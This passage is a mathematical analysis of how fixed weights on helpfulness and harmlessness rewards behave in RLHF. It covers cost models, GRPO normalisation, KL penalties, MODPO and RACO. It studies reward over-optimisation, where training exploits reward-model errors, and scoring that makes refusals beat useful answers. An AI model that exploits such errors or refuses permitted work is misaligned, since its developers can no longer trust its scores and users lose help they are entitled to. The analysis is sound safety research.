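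Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. In their counterexample, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both labelled safe, but annotators consistently judge $y_2$ slightly more harmful. The cost of $y_1$ is fixed at $C_1=-0.9$. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the part of the loss that involves $y_2$ is

$$-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1)-K\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

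The comparisons push $C_2$ up and the labels push it down. At the minimum the two forces balance:

$$\frac{N}{K}=\sigma(C_2)\big(1+e^{\,C_2-C_1}\big).$$

If $C_2=0.1$, the right-hand side is about 1.95. Pandit and colleagues note that $K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the ratio of pairs to responses is $(K-1)/2$. With five responses the ratio is 2, which exceeds 1.95, so the safe response gets a positive cost and falls on the unsafe side of the boundary.

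The argument depends on counting each response's label once. The loss that Dai and colleagues state adds up the label terms over pairs, so a response that appears in $N$ comparisons also contributes its label $N$ times. Replacing $K$ with $N$ gives

$$\sigma(C_2)=\sigma(C_1-C_2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C_2=\tfrac{1}{2}C_1=-0.45,$$

and $y_2$ stays safe.

The same conclusion holds for any number of responses, provided that training can set each cost freely and that no annotator ranks a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one. Ji and colleagues enforced that ordering. Suppose some safe response had a positive cost at the minimum, and take the safe response with the highest cost. In every pair that includes this response, its safe label pushes its cost down with a force of more than one half. The comparison pushes its cost up only if the other response is ranked less harmful. By the ordering,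 that other response must also be safe, so its cost is no higher and the upward force is at most one half. The net force is therefore downward, which contradicts the assumption that the costs were at the minimum.

A real cost model can still score safe responses as unsafe, because it scores all responses with the same network parameters. Pandit and colleagues collected 1,000 responses from the model trained by Dai and colleagues and scored them with two cost models. The cost model from Safe RLHF rated only 94 as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that more than 700 were. One response it misjudged was to a request for help with getting sensitive information from government databases. The response described social engineering as dangerous and unethical and told the user not to attempt it, but the cost model rated it unsafe, apparently because of its vocabulary. The comparison may favor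 the paper's own cost model, which was trained on the same kind of curated data as the test prompts.

These counts are more relevant to limits than to weights. If the cost model simply scores all responses to a prompt too high, their ranking does not change and a fixed weight works as before. Even in the counterexample, $y_2$ correctly has a higher cost than $y_1$. Sensitivity to particular words is a more serious problem for a weight, because it can affect one response to a prompt but not another.

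### Rewards that training rescales

The weight developers specify may also differ from the one training applies. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting value, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response. Subtracting the average also removes any constant $b(x)$.

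The simplest way to combine two rewards is to take their weighted sum and then normalise it. This preserves the weights on the raw scores, but the reward that varies more has more influence. If helpfulness varies by 3 points within a group and harmlessness by 0.3, equal weights give helpfulness ten times the influence. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning sheet music into programs, warns that components with high variance can dominate even when the designer gives the others substantial weights.

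*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, mainly to avoid losing information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored pass or fail on two tests. If one response fails both tests, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. With separate normalisation, its advantage is 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both.

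Separate normalisation also changes what a weight means. Up to a common factor, it applies an effective weight of

$$w_{\text{eff}}(x)=w\,\frac{\sigma_0(x)}{\sigma_{\text{eth}}(x)}$$

to the raw harmlessness score, where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_{\text{eth}}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group. If $w=1$, a prompt on which helpfulness varies by 2 and harmlessness by 0.5 has an effective weight of 4. If the spreads are reversed, it has an effective weight of 0.25. A designer who had calculated that $w$ must exceed 1 on the raw scores would have enough weight on one prompt and too little on the other.

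The effective weight also changes during training. Suppose harmlessness is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a violation. If half of a group of 16 responses are violations, the standard deviation is 0.5. With one violation, it falls to 0.24, which roughly doubles the effective weight. With no violations, the standard deviation is zero and harmlessness stops affecting training on that prompt. At one violation per 1,000 responses, about 98% of groups would contain none. The effective weight is therefore highest when violations are rare, but most groups then provide no information about them.

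Liu and colleagues also tested how much a weight affects behaviour. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to models learning the easier reward first, whatever its weight. The share could also have stayed nearly flat if difficulty played no role, since one policy can remain optimal over a range of weights, as in the Public Civility Game. But difficulty can matter when training stops short of the optimum, because the model may have learned mainly the easier reward.

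Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length then steadily increased the share of over-long answers. A developer could likewise reward helpfulness only when a response is harmless enough, but this rule needs a threshold, so the harmlessness score would need a reliable zero point.

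### When the harmlessness score is wrong

So far the scores have ranked responses correctly, though in unfamiliar units. Now suppose the scores contain errors, and a prompt has one safe response and one harmful response. The harmful response's helpfulness score is higher by $h$, and its true harmlessness is lower by $g$. If the harmlessness scores were correct, any harmlessness weight above $h/g$ would rank the safe response first.

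If each learned harmlessness score can be wrong by up to $\delta$, the model may score the safe response $\delta$ too low and the rival $\delta$ too high. The measured gap is then only $g-2\delta$. The safe response is certain to win if

$$w>\frac{h}{g-2\delta},\qquad\text{provided that } g>2\delta.$$

Suppose the safer response scores 1 point higher on harmlessness and its rival scores 2 points higher on helpfulness. If the scores are correct, the safer response wins when the harmlessness weight is above 2. If each harmlessness score can be off by up to 0.3, the measured harmlessness gap could shrink to 0.4, and the weight would have to be above 5. If the errors can reach 0.5, the measured gap may be zero, and no finite weight is guaranteed to work. With larger errors, the rival may get the higher harmlessness score, and then raising the weight helps the rival.

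Errors in the helpfulness model do not appear in this formula, because $h$ is the gap between the scores used in training, which developers can read directly. These errors affect only whether the winning response is really the most helpful of the safe ones. An error that shifts both responses' scores equally cancels out.

Across many prompts, the pair with the largest ratio sets the weight, and any pair with a true gap of $2\delta$ or less escapes the guarantee altogether. A weaker guarantee survives. Suppose the helpfulness scores for a prompt never differ by more than $M$. The response with the highest combined score can then trail the most harmless one by at most $M/w$ in measured harmlessness, so its true shortfall is at most

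$$\frac{M}{w}+2\delta.$$

With $M=2$ and $\delta=0.3$, the bound is 1.0 at a weight of 5 and 0.7 at a weight of 20, and it stays at or above 0.6 for any weight.

This may seem to favour very large weights, but a large weight multiplies errors as well. If $e(x,y)$ is the error in the harmlessness score, training maximises

$$R_0(x,y)+w\,R_{\text{eth}}(x,y)+w\,e(x,y).$$

Suppose a useful answer and a refusal are equally harmless. The useful answer scores 2 points higher on helpfulness, but the harmlessness model scores the refusal 0.2 too high, perhaps because it contains fewer alarming words. The useful answer then wins only if the weight on harmlessness is below 10. The last step of the theorem's proof relies on exact ties between ethical policies. Small scoring errors break those ties, and with a large enough weight they outweigh real differences in helpfulness.

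So a designer who wants both results needs a weight large enough to rule out the harmful rival and small enough to keep the useful answer ahead of the refusal. If the helpfulness gap is $h$ in both comparisons, the guaranteed range is

$$\frac{h}{g-2\delta}<w<\frac{h}{2\delta},$$

which contains a weight only if $g>4\delta$. With $h=2$, $g=1$ and errors of up to 0.1, any weight between 2.5 and 10 works. With errors of up to 0.3, the weight would have to be above 5 and below 3.3, so no weight guarantees both.

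Pandit and colleagues derive a related bound for average errors. If the reward and cost models each have a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the mean squared error of the combined score is at most $(1+w)^2\epsilon$. This bound is $9\epsilon$ at a weight of $w=2$ and $36\epsilon$ at $w=5$.

### Over-optimisation

Training also favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. As a result, beyond some point the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a second reward model in place of human judgement. They note that this set-up misses another source of error, since people sometimes choose responses that only appear to match what they want.

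Bai and colleagues looked for the effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and scored the outputs with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. The test detects errors specific to one half of the data, but it would miss any error that both halves share because the same annotators produced both.

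Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied overoptimization with combined rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with a reference reply, including synonyms and phrasing, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. They measured "true" quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and variety, without human ratings. When they trained on either reward alone, quality first rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the results to find the best pair of reward values, which differed from the values at which quality peaked when each reward was used alone. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards.

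So when someone chooses a weight, the most useful value of one reward depends on the other. The best weight also depends on how long training lasts. Moskovitz and colleagues picked the best fixed weights from ten trial runs of 128,000 steps each. When they trained for three times as long, these weights did worse than a method that adjusts the weights during training. The theorem becomes more relevant as the policy gets closer to the optimum, but with a learned reward, getting closer to the optimum can make the true result worse.

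The formula for the weight requires a limit on the reward model's error for every response that could win. Developers usually report accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that the model ranks as people did. Accuracy does not provide this limit, because it is an average over the test pairs and ignores how far off a wrong score is. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies.

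*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that over-optimisation should not occur if a reward model's errors are independent of true quality and very large errors are sufficiently rare. Its tests suggested that very large errors were rare in the reward models it examined, yet Gao and colleagues had observed over-optimisation. The paper proposes that the errors depend on quality, because responses that exploit the reward model tend to have features that people dislike. If so, a harmlessness model could be accurate on average and still misjudge the responses that training favours when harmlessness has a large weight.

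### Learning the weights as well

Some of the problem with units goes away if people also judge the trade-off itself. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to MDPs. For each pair of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), each person indicates which is better on each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm learns one reward per value for the whole society and a set of weights for each group of people with similar priorities. It assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means but may disagree about its importance.

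The overall judgements put the separate reward scores on a common scale. If noisy annotators halve the harmlessness scores, a weight fitted to people's overall choices doubles to compensate. For an assistant, this would mean asking annotators which response they prefer overall, in addition to the two separate rankings. However, the fitted weight describes how people trade one value against another, so it need not be large enough to put harmlessness first unless the people surveyed always do so themselves. The method's measure of success, the share of pairs that the learned rewards rank as people do, also does not limit the error on any single trajectory.

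*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines five separate utilities, four for safety and one for the agent's task, in a fixed order of importance. Their weights are far enough apart that the more important utilities dominate. The result still bounds the probability of a safety violation when each utility is learned with a small mean squared error and the agent's plan is slightly worse than optimal. These conditions are closer to RLHF than those of the original theorem.

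Developers would have trouble confirming that RLHF meets these conditions. Mean squared error requires the learned and true scores to be in the same units, but comparisons between responses don't determine the scores' additive constant, and they give a scale that depends on how reliable the annotators are. Training also doesn't measure how far the language model is from the best policy. In addition, the average error has to be small over the right set of responses. With a mean squared error of 0.01, at most 11% of scores can be off by more than 0.3. But if developers measure the error on responses from the reference model, a response that it writes one time in a million can have a score that is 100 points too high and add only 0.01 to the mean squared error. If that score has a weight of 5, a policy that learns to give the response every time gains 500 points from the error.

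## Fixed weights under a KL penalty

Even if both scores were exactly right, the KL penalty would change which policy is best. The policy can respond to each prompt independently, so we only need to solve the problem for a single prompt $x$.

### The penalised optimum

Let $S(x,y)=R_0(x,y)+w\,R_{\text{eth}}(x,y)$ be the combined score. For one prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[S(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

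Now define a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{S/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_0(x,y)+w\,R_{\text{eth}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that does the rescaling. Taking logarithms gives $S=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

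$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists had reached by 2007.

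The exponential of a finite number is positive, so any response with positive reference probability keeps positive probability at every finite $w$. *DreOPD* (2026), which deals with another kind of generative model, proves more generally that if the reward is bounded, the optimum and the reference model give non-zero probability to the same set of outputs. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so this set includes harmful text. Taken literally, the ethical MDP theorem therefore fails, because no finite weight makes the optimal policy ethical on a prompt that has even one response below the highest harmlessness score.

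### One safe response and one unsafe response

How badly it fails depends on the numbers. Take again a safe response and an unsafe one that is 2 points more helpful but 1 point less harmless, for which the threshold without the penalty is 2. Suppose the reference model gives the two equally often. With the penalty, the formula gives these rates for the unsafe response:

| Weight $w$ | No penalty | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ |
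|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 100% | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | Tie | 50% | 50% |
| 2.1 | 0 | 27% | 48% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.67% | 38% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 27% |
| 3.38 | 0 | 1 in a million | 20% |
| 15.8 | 0 | Below 1 in $10^{59}$ | 1 in a million |

A designer who computed the threshold correctly and added a small margin would choose $w=2.1$, and the best policy would still give the unsafe response about a quarter of the time.

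To get a general formula, let the unsafe response be $h$ more helpful and $g$ less harmless, and let $p_u$ and $p_s$ be the reference probabilities of the unsafe and safe responses. Dividing one optimal probability by the other removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{unsafe})}{\pi^*(\text{safe})}=\frac{p_u}{p_s}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{h-wg}{\beta}\right).$$

Setting the unsafe probability to a tolerated rate $\varepsilon$ and solving for the weight gives

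$$w_\varepsilon=\frac{h}{g}+\frac{\beta}{g}\left[\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{p_u}{p_s}\right].$$

The first term is the old threshold. The second term raises it by an amount that grows with the penalty strength $\beta$ and with the logarithm of the strictness required. In the example, each tenfold cut in the rate adds 0.23 to the required weight when $\beta=0.1$ and 2.3 when $\beta=1$.

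The extra weight needed also depends on the reference model. If that model gave the unsafe response once in 1,000 times, reducing the rate to one in a million would require a weight of 2.69 instead of 3.38. If it gave the unsafe response 99% of the time, the required weight would be 3.84. Earlier training that makes harmful answers rare therefore lowers the weight needed later, an effect that has no counterpart in the ethical MDP.

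The same formula works for groups of responses. Let $p_u$ and $p_s$ be the total reference probabilities of the unsafe and safe groups. Suppose that every unsafe response is at most $h$ more helpful and at least $g$ less harmless than every safe one. Then any weight of at least $w_\varepsilon$ keeps the total unsafe probability at or below $\varepsilon$. If there are several prompts, the largest of their $w_\varepsilon$ values is enough for all of them.

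### Corners and curves

In an example without the penalty, the safe response has value $(0,0)$ and the unsafe one has value $(2,-1)$, with helpfulness listed first. A policy that gives the unsafe response with probability $p$ has value $(2p,-p)$, so the values of all policies lie on the segment between these two points. With weight $w$ on the second component, the policy's combined score is $(2-w)p$. This is linear in $p$, so the maximum is at one end of the segment unless $w=2$, when all policies tie. With more responses, the segment becomes a polygon and the score has its maximum at a corner. Once the weight is high enough to make the ethical-optimal corner the best one, that corner remains the best at every higher weight.

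The penalty adds a curved term. Dropping the unsafe response altogether costs only $0.69\beta$ in total, but the last traces of probability are the expensive ones. At an unsafe rate of $p$, a small increase in $p$ reduces the penalty at a rate of

$$\beta\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.69 when $p$ is one in a thousand, 1.38 at one in a million and 2.76 at one in a trillion. It grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, whereas the reward lost by raising $p$ is always $w-2$ per unit. So for any finite weight, there is some small $p$ at which raising $p$ slightly improves the objective. The optimum is where the two rates are equal, which is close to $p=0$ but never exactly there.

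*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) analyzes this geometry for finite MDPs with a KL penalty. Subtracting the penalty from each objective makes the frontier a smooth curve. If the policies visit every state often enough, each weight has a unique optimum that gives every action positive probability, and changing the weight moves the optimum continuously along the curve.

For a single prompt, they also derive how fast the policy moves as the weight changes. The speed is the variance of the difference between the two rewards, divided by $\beta$, apart from a factor that depends mildly on the weight. In the two-response example this variance is $9p(1-p)$, so the policy changes fastest near an even split and hardly moves once it has nearly settled on one response. With $\beta=0.1$, raising $w$ from 3 to 3.38 cuts the unsafe rate by a factor of 45 but improves average harmlessness by only 0.00004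 points. A plot of average scores would therefore flatten out as though the policy had reached a corner, even while the unsafe rate was still falling sharply.

### A finite weight for any tolerated rate

A weaker theorem still holds. For any non-zero rate $\varepsilon$, and under the conditions on $h$ and $g$ above, some finite weight keeps the rate of unsafe responses at or below $\varepsilon$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this weight approaches the original threshold.

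The theorem's other guarantee, that the agent does best on its own task among ethical policies, holds less well. Suppose the reference model gives two equally harmless responses equally often, and one is 0.5 points more helpful. The harmlessness terms cancel in the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy, so the more helpful response is $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times as likely as the other. When the policy gives one of these two responses, it gives the less helpful one 38% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 0.7% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, whatever the value of $w$. Only a smaller $\beta$ reduces this share, but it also gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in the scores.

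Many developers write the weights differently, and the difference matters under a penalty. They give helpfulness a weight $v$ and harmlessness a weight $1-v$, so that the two add up to 1. Without a penalty this is the same as using $w=(1-v)/v$. With a penalty, dividing by $v$ also turns $\beta$ into $\beta/v$, and the ratio of unsafe to safe becomes

$$\frac{p_u}{p_s}\exp\!\left(\frac{vh-(1-v)g}{\beta}\right).$$

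Even at $v=0$, where harmlessness has all the weight, the exponent is only $-g/\beta$. In the example, the lowest unsafe rate that any choice of weights can achieve is therefore 1 in 22,000 with $\beta=0.1$ and 12% with $\beta=0.5$. A developer who needs a rate of one in a million has to reduce $\beta$ to about 0.072.

Some researchers fix the divergence instead of $\beta$. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) does this to compare weights fairly when training a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness and harmlessness. But if the optimum's divergence is fixed at 0.5 in the two-response example, the unsafe rate is about 4.8% at every weight above 2, because $\beta$ has to rise with the weight. A weight alone therefore doesn't guarantee any particular unsafe rate, so a developer has to state it together with $\beta$, the reference model and the way the weights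 are scaled.

### Training for a fixed weight without reinforcement learning

The formula for the optimum also lets developers train for a given weight without a reinforcement-learning loop. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves the formula for the reward, which equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt when the policy $\pi$ is optimal. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels, and developers can fit the language model directly to human comparisons.

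Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend this to several rewards and call the method MODPO. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and $w$ on harmlessness, the formula gives

$$R_0=\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-w\,R_{\text{eth}}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss for helpfulness comparisons gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-w\big[R_{\text{eth}}(x,y_w)-R_{\text{eth}}(x,y_l)\big]\right)\right],$$

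where $y_w$ is the response that annotators found more helpful. (The paper uses weights that add up to 1, which changes the constants but not the idea.) The last term is a margin. If the more helpful response is also more harmful, the margin accounts for part of the annotators' preference, and the policy has less reason to favour that response.

In the two-response example, annotators who judge only helpfulness choose the unsafe response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a helpfulness difference of 2. At the minimum of the loss, $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the unsafe response, plus $w$, equals 2. The change in log-odds is therefore $(2-w)/\beta$, the same as in the penalised optimum. With $w=2.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the change is $-1$ and the unsafe rate is again 27%.

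MODPO replaces the training loop but keeps the KL penalty and its consequences. For the safety experiments, it first needed a harmlessness score, which Zhou and colleagues obtained by training a separate language model on the harmlessness comparisons and using its log-probabilities relative to the reference model. They then trained one model per weight on the helpfulness comparisons.

### The sweeps

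Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, starting from a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of the language model Alpaca. They set the weight on helpfulness to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and tested each weight with $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$. To have a known target, they first relabelled the comparisons with two published reward models and treated their scores as the truth.

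For the two-response example, the formula predicts these unsafe rates at the same settings:

| Weight on helpfulness | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 99.97% | 83% |
| 0.8 | Over 99.99% | 94% |
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 98% |

With the weaker penalty, nearly all the change happens between two neighbouring weights. A real sweep averages over many prompts with different thresholds, which should smooth the curve but still leave its points unevenly spaced.

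Where the experiments can be compared with the formula, the results mostly go in the direction it predicts. The models that Zhou and colleagues trained with $\beta=0.1$ moved further from the reference model than those trained with $\beta=0.5$. For $\beta=0.5$, they matched the average divergence by choosing the best of 64 sampled responses, which implies a divergence of about 3.2. For $\beta=0.1$, matching it required too many samples to be practical. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that a model trained on harmlessness alone had the highest harmlessness score of the models compared and a much lower helpfulness score, as expected at the end of a sweep.

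Evenly spaced weights also gave unevenly spaced points on the frontier when Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality, another for factual faithfulness and $\beta=0.05$. The longest gap between neighbouring points was about six times the shortest. Choosing weights to follow the curve reduced this ratio to about three, though the figure varied a great deal between batches of 64 prompts.

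The comparison between MODPO and ordinary weighted RLHF fits the formula less well. In theory both have the same optimum, but their frontiers differed. MODPO was at least as good overall and tended to do better on helpfulness, while RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to achieve with reinforcement learning because the model only has to refuse to reply. At $\beta=0.5$ MODPO's lead was larger, but its models had also moved somewhat further from the reference model. Some of the difference between the methods could come from their learned reward models, which were built differently. The rest must come from training that stopped short of the optimum. The published plots also leave out results that aren't on a frontier, so they can't show how far a typical run ended from its target.

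MODPO's clearest advantage was that it used less compute, at 4.0 GPU hours per model on the safety task compared with 13.8 for weighted RLHF. Training a model for every weight still takes a lot of compute, so Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead train a single model that takes the weights from its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They report using about a tenth of the compute needed to train one model per weight. This weakens a guarantee if users can set the weights themselves, since anyone could then ask for a weight below the threshold.

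### Weighting losses instead of rewards

RACO, a more recent successor to MODPO, does not use a harmlessness score. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compute one DPO loss from helpfulness comparisons and another from harmlessness comparisons, and weight the losses. They point out that the two losses often push the model's parameters in opposite directions, so a plain weighted sum improves one objective at the expense of the other. RACO adjusts each training step towards a direction that improves both objectives, and limits the adjustment so that an objective with a small weight cannot dominate the step.

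The RACO experiments on BeaverTails used versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's outputs with those of two other methods, giving priority to harmlessness. With the instruction-trained Qwen model and a helpfulness weight of 0.2, RACO won 64% of comparisons against one method and 79% against the other. With the base Qwen model at the same weight, it won 58% and 43%. At high harmlessness weights, RACO's responses were slightly less harmless than those of the other methods but much more helpful. This may be a better trade-off, but it gives up some harmlessness at the weights that matter most to someone who wants a guarantee of it.

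Weighting losses also has a different optimum from weighting rewards. Suppose both sets of annotators judge the same pair and follow the Bradley–Terry model. With a weight $v$ on the helpfulness loss, let $z$ be $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the unsafe response. The minimum of the weighted loss is at

$$\sigma(z)=v\,\sigma(h)+(1-v)\,\sigma(-g).$$

The method averages the annotators' vote shares, whereas MODPO adds up the scores behind them. Once nearly everyone agrees that a response is more harmful, making it far more harmful barely changes the vote share. For example, with $h=2$, $g=10$, equal weights, $\beta=0.1$ and two responses that are equally likely in the reference model, weighting the rewards gives the unsafe response a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$, but weighting the losses gives it 8.4%. As long as helpfulness keeps a fixed positive weight, $\sigma(z)$ has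 a floor that no amount of harm can lower.

RACO shares this limit. Chen and colleagues prove that if their training converges, it converges to a critical point of the same weighted loss, and in this two-response case the loss has only one critical point. RACO's advantage in the experiments must therefore come from how training moves through the parameters of a real network, and the weaker theorem for weighted rewards does not apply to that process.

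### The optimisation error

All the rates computed from the formula assume that training reaches $\pi^*$. The rearranged objective shows what happens if it does not. As *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also derives, the shortfall of any policy is exactly

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$ and $w=3.38$, the optimal policy gives the unsafe response one time in a million. A policy that gives it 1% of the time does so 10,000 times as often, but its objective is only 0.008 points lower. Doubling the rate from one to two in a million lowers the objective by about 0.00000004. Training can therefore look finished long before the unsafe rate gets close to the predicted one.

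More training removes only part of this error, because a network that uses the same parameters for every prompt may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO both recover the true optimum under ideal conditions. It then analyses the gap that remains, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, when the model cannot express the optimal policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the error caused by the network's limits from the error in estimating preferences from finite data.

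A developer can estimate $\pi^*$ without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) samples 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model and reweights them by the exponential of their scores. Repeating this for a range of weights would give predictions to compare with the trained models. The method works best for common behaviour. A response that the reference model gives one time in a million would appear in fewer than 1% of sets of 8,192 responses, so the estimate would usually miss a rare response with a very high score.

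## Very large response spaces and graded harmlessness scores

Even if there is no KL penalty, the scores are correct and training finds the optimum, the weight theorem still requires a finite problem. RLHF is finite, but the weight the theorem guarantees can be enormous and may not produce the behaviour developers want.

### Finite, but too large to search

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, and developers limit the length of prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, each prompt has about $100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$ possible responses. Because the numbers of prompts and responses are both finite, one of the responses that fall short of the highest harmlessness score must have the largest ratio of helpfulness gained to harmlessness lost. So the existence theorem applies to RLHF without a KL penalty, and some finite weight makes every optimal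 policy ethical-optimal.

Computing that weight is much harder. Convex Hull Value Iteration took almost five hours on a grid world with fewer than a million states, and in the token-by-token MDP every unfinished response is a state. At a billion responses a second, a computer running since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than $10^{27}$ responses.

The hull for one prompt may contain only a few responses, but finding them means maximising the weighted score over all $10^{5000}$ candidates, repeatedly, with a different weight each time. Reinforcement learning does this approximately and cannot prove that no better response exists. Researchers in machine ethics met the same obstacle in far smaller problems. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the earlier exact method as limited to small-scale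 problems and replace it with an approximate one based on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values. An approximate hull can miss the rival that sets the threshold, and the resulting weight is then too small.

The cruder bound $M/\delta$ needs no search, because computers store scores with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about $2.4\times10^{-7}$ apart. If the highest harmlessness score for every prompt lies in that range, and helpfulness scores never differ by more than 10, any weight above about 42 million is enough. But a harmlessness score of 3 multiplied by 42 million is about 126 million, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 2 points of helpfulness would change nothing. The policy would be as harmless as the score allows, but it could no longer use the helpfulness score to choose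 between equally harmless responses.

### The worst prompt sets the weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require their inequality to hold in every state, and in RLHF the states are prompts. The minimal ethical weight is therefore the largest ratio on any prompt.

If a response to one prompt is 2 points more helpful than the most harmless response and 0.001 points less harmless, the weight on harmlessness must exceed $2/0.001=2{,}000$, even if a weight of 1 would be enough for every other prompt. Averaging over prompts doesn't lower this threshold, because an optimal policy has to be optimal on every prompt that can occur, however rare.

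Such near-ties are likely when there are many responses. If the harmlessness scores of 1,000 responses were drawn uniformly at random from a one-point range, the top two would be about 0.001 apart on average. With a million responses, they would be about a millionth apart. The required weight is therefore always finite, but it can keep rising as the number of responses grows.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a harmlessness gap of 0.001 means that annotators would prefer the more harmless response 50.025% of the time. Distinguishing this reliably from a coin toss would take about 16 million comparisons of that one pair. A weight above 2,000 would therefore enforce a difference that no realistic dataset could establish.

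### Refusal, careful answer, dangerous answer

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The assistant can refuse, name the combinations to avoid and explain the precautions, or give instructions for producing a toxic gas. The harmlessness model scores the careful answer slightly below the refusal, since even a warning contains information that somebody could misuse. These scores are invented:

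| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at $w=0.1$ | Sum at $w=1$ | Sum at $w=10$ | Sum at $w=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 | 150 |
| Careful answer | 4 | 2.9 | 4.29 | 6.9 | 33 | 149 |
| Dangerous answer | 5 | −6 | 4.4 | −1 | −55 | −295 |

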